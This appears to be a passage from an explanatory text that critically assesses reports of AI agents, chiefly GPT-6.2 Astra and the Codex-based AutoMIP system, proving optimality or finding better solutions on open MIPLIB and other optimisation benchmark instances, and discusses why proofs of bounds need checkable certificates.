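The job-shop agents worked on one family of scheduling problems, whereas MIPLIB's open instances come from many fields. In November 2026, Dmitry Rybin, a researcher at AutoKernel, gave ten of these instances to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Rybin (2026) concludes in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization* that a single agent now outperforms all human-designed software at finding and proving optimal solutions within 30 to 60 minutes. Astra proved optimality on at least three instances that MIPLIB listed as open. How far this result supports a comparison with commercial solvers depends on what "open" means and on what Astra had to do that the solvers had not done.

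### Easy, hard and open

MIPLIB 2010 classified an instance as easy if a commercial solver could solve it within an hour, hard if someone had solved it but not under those conditions, and unsolved otherwise. The current edition also counts an instance as easy if an academic solver can solve it within an hour, according to ojAlgo's *MIP Benchmark* (2026).

An open instance may lack a good solution, a proof of optimality, or both. Nobody had found a feasible solution for f2000, a MIPLIB 2010 instance, until August 2018. Other open instances had an optimal solution on file for years before anyone could prove it was optimal.

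The easier open MIPLIB instances tend to be solved quickly, so those still open in 2026 tend to be harder. *MIPLIB 2017* (Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues, 2019) describes how the current edition's instances were selected from 5,721 candidates. Researchers solved six open instances within four days of that edition's release in November 2018, and MIPLIB recorded solutions to nine more before the end of the month.

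But the "open" label doesn't measure how hard anyone has tried to solve an instance since the label was assigned. In July 2018, two instances in the 2010 edition moved straight from open (unsolved) to easy (solved by a commercial solver in less than an hour). A 2024 update in MIPLIB's change log lists one new optimum and 30 changes of status, many of them to easy. One of these is sorrell3, the instance whose hidden rule an expert had to guess for MIPLIB-NL.

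Rybin writes that nine years of work on commercial solvers and human-designed algorithms had failed on his ten instances. For one of them, the record is a single Gurobi run from 2019, five major versions ago. In his remarks on his method, Rybin doesn't mention any new runs of a current solver, which would be the simplest way to find out whether any of the instances had become easy in the meantime.

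### Eleven minutes, or no progress in 150

Rybin gave each problem to one agent, with a file containing the objective and constraints. The agent's instructions were to "discover and prove best possible lower and upper bounds" and to design specialised algorithms. It could search the internet. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) lists the outcomes of a first series of five runs.

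| Instance | Result | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | proved optimal | 11 |
| bppc6-06 | proved optimal, with a value of 208 | 20 |
| bab3 | proved optimal | 34 |
| momentum3 | better solution and tighter bound, still open | 150 |
| comp12-2idx | no improvement | 150 |

These five runs averaged 73 minutes. Rybin's average of 30 minutes covers all his problems, including those from other libraries.

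The instance bppc6-06 is a packing problem. In December 2019, Gurobi 9.0 found a solution with a value of 208 after about 11 hours on 48 threads. Seven years later, Astra proved that no better one exists. That proof had been missing, so the achievement is real. But Gurobi had to find the solution, whereas Astra could look it up, since MIPLIB publishes its best known solutions, and needed only to prove it optimal. Radar Digital's comparison of Astra's 20 minutes with Gurobi's 11 hours therefore doesn't measure a speed-up.

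Size doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. The routing instance bab3 has 393,800 variables and 23,069 constraints, and Astra took only 14 minutes longer on it than on bppc6-06. Rybin also reports that agents handled problems with several million variables.

The agents combined their own heuristics and tree searches with mathematical arguments, and called human-designed open-source solvers for linear subproblems. They may also have used more from the web than the published incumbents. Rybin chose problems with no optimum reported online, but found that in a few cases an optimum was already mentioned in the literature outside the benchmark sites.

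He also tried libraries of other problem types. Astra fully solved ten problems that he selected as open from SDPLIB, a collection of semidefinite programs, in which a matrix of variables must have no negative eigenvalues. These problems need no branching, because they have no whole-number variables and any local optimum is also the global one. Their difficulty comes more from size and numerical accuracy, so solving one is a different kind of achievement from solving a MIP. He also tested ten open problems from QPLIB, where the objective can be quadratic. On open problems from MINLPLib, which allows more general nonlinear functions, Astra's main advantage was in proving lower bounds.

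In a less successful experiment, Rybin posed the training of an image classifier with 4.6 million parameters as an optimisation problem. Astra's network classified every training image correctly but only about 70% of new ones, compared with 85% for an ordinary baseline. Astra optimised only what the file contained, and the network's results on new images got worse as the objective improved.

### Checking a solution and checking a bound

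A new solution is easy to check by substituting its values into every constraint and recalculating the objective, which takes one pass through the data even for bab3. *miplib 2010 mixed integer programming library version 5* describes the program that MIPLIB has supplied for this since its 2010 edition. Exact arithmetic, which keeps fractions as fractions, prevents the check from adding rounding errors of its own.

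A bound is harder to check because it applies to every feasible solution. In the bag problem, the branch-and-bound table records the complete search, which ends in three cases: without item 2 the value is at most 17, with item 2 but not item 1 it is at most 20, and items 1 and 2 together are too heavy. To check the bound, a reader has to confirm that these cases cover every packing and that each limit is right.

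In a large search, the limits come from linear relaxations, and a solver can save the numbers that prove them. For the first relaxation of the bag problem, these numbers are 13/6 for the weight limit, 4/3 for x₁ ≤ 1 and 1/2 for x₃ ≤ 1. Multiplying each constraint by its number and adding the results gives

10x₁ + 13x₂ + 7x₃ ≤ (13/6) × 9 + 4/3 + 1/2 = 21.33.

The left side is the objective, so no packing can be worth more than 21.33. Anyone can confirm this without knowing how the solver found the three numbers. A file that lists every branch, with such numbers for each final case, is called a certificate. A short independent program can check it, although the file may be very large if the search had millions of branches.

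Sometimes an argument can prove a bound without a search. Items 1 and 2 don't fit together, so that pair contributes at most 13, and item 3 adds at most 7. No packing is therefore worth more than 20. Such an argument can settle an instance that branch and bound can't solve, but a mathematician has to check it, or someone has to write it in a language that a computer can check.

Agents can also write formal proofs. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A bound for a packing problem is a far smaller theorem, so it seems reasonable to ask an agent for a checkable proof along with its answer.

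Checking matters more for bounds than for solutions because the result of a faulty search doesn't reveal the fault. Suppose a custom tree search for the bag problem wrongly skips the branch with item 2. It returns items 1 and 3, worth 17, and reports them as optimal. The packing is feasible and its value is correct, so the solution passes every test. Only finding a better packing or inspecting the search would expose the error.

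Commercial solvers can make such mistakes too. Gurobi doesn't provide a mathematical proof with its OPTIMAL status, and some MIPLIB instances are presumably listed as solved on the basis of a solver's log. But Gurobi's code has been tested on thousands of customers' models, while an agent may have written its tree search twenty minutes earlier and run it on only one file. This difference wouldn't matter if the solver produced a certificate, because the result could then be checked directly.

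Rybin describes the agents' methods for all the problems together and attaches no certificates to his note. He doesn't say which proofs rest on a completed search and which rest on an argument. Readers can check the better solution to momentum3 by substituting it into the model, but the tighter bound needs its own proof. According to Radar Digital, MIPLIB still listed the three solved instances as open on 26 November. If the library applies its older definition, Astra's proofs would make them "hard" rather than "easy", because "easy" requires a general solver to finish within an hour.

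### Three hundred agents or one

Anthropic had reported similar results on MIPLIB about two weeks earlier, using 300 agents running Claude Fable 5.2. Rybin cites this and adds that one agent and a short time limit are enough.

That comparison depends on how the 300 agents divided the work, which Rybin doesn't explain. If they all worked on the same instance, one Astra agent achieved something similar with far fewer resources. If each took a different instance, the two set-ups were nearly the same, and 300 is just the number of problems Anthropic tried. Comparing them also requires knowing the instances, the running times, and whether Anthropic's agents had web access. Those in the Fermat experiment had none, though they started with 47 lemmas from an earlier proof.

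### Better solutions on 31 of 60 instances

Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, ran a larger test in September. Their system, AutoMIP, is a set of instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, here with the older model GPT-5.5. It had up to 12 hours on a 12-core Apple computer for each of 60 open MIPLIB instances, and found new best solutions for 31.

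AutoMIP first has the agent study the problem and write down five to ten approaches, such as splitting the problem into parts or tightening its formulation. The agent develops one approach until it stops improving, then picks another at random from the unused ones. AutoMIP keeps the code and solutions from every earlier experiment and chooses a suitable one to continue from, so an agent that has written a working local search can return to it hours later with a new idea.

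Gu and colleagues counted an attempt on an open instance as a success if it beat the best known solution, or found the first feasible one where none was known. They did not require a bound, so an instance can remain open after a success. The recorded value of 208 for bppc6-06 was already optimal, so an agent would fail on that instance under this rule even if it proved the optimum. Some of the 29 instances without a new best solution may also have had optimal records, so the 31 successes are a lower limit on how often the agent found a solution at least as good as the record.

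AutoMIP found new best solutions for 52 of 60 MINLPLib instances. The higher rate may mean that earlier researchers had put less effort into finding the previous best solutions, or that general solvers are weaker on nonlinear problems. The second explanation would fit Rybin's finding that Astra made large improvements to the lower bounds on such problems.

### One instance at a time

An agent's program for an open instance has to work only once, on one file. It can rely on any regularity in that file, and the agent can rewrite it after it fails. Gurobi at its default settings has to handle any file without being adjusted for it.

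Adapting to the instance helps even when using only general solvers. ojAlgo's developers selected 148 MIPLIB models with at most 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints, and ran several solvers on them, including some commercial ones. No solver solved all 148, and each solved some that others could not. Even without new solver code, choosing the right solver for each model would therefore solve more models than using any one solver for all of them.

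A closer comparison for Astra would be an optimisation specialist who has Gurobi and the same web access, and who can reformulate the problem and change the settings. The specialist would probably need days where the agent needs half an hour. That is a strong practical argument for agents, but it is about the time expert work takes rather than the quality of the solvers.

The half hour appears to include designing and writing the algorithm, which the 30-minute job-shop runs excluded. That total is the relevant time for a decision a firm makes once, such as where to build a network of depots, and the program doesn't need to work on other data. A firm with new orders every morning would need a reusable solver. Neither Rybin's results nor AutoMIP's new records show how often a program written for one MIPLIB instance would work on another.

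Some researchers are trying to put such tailored methods into a general solver. In *Agentic MIP Research* (2026), agents write plugins for the open-source solver SCIP. Each plugin looks for a particular pattern among the constraints and, where it finds one, uses a special rule to exclude values that no feasible solution can take. SCIP handles the rest of the search. Based on their experiments, the researchers expect more methods that switch on only for specific instances.

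A faulty plugin could exclude the best solution and produce a false proof of optimality, just as a faulty custom search could. The framework therefore tests each rule before using it, partly by listing every solution of small cases and checking that the rule removes no valid ones.
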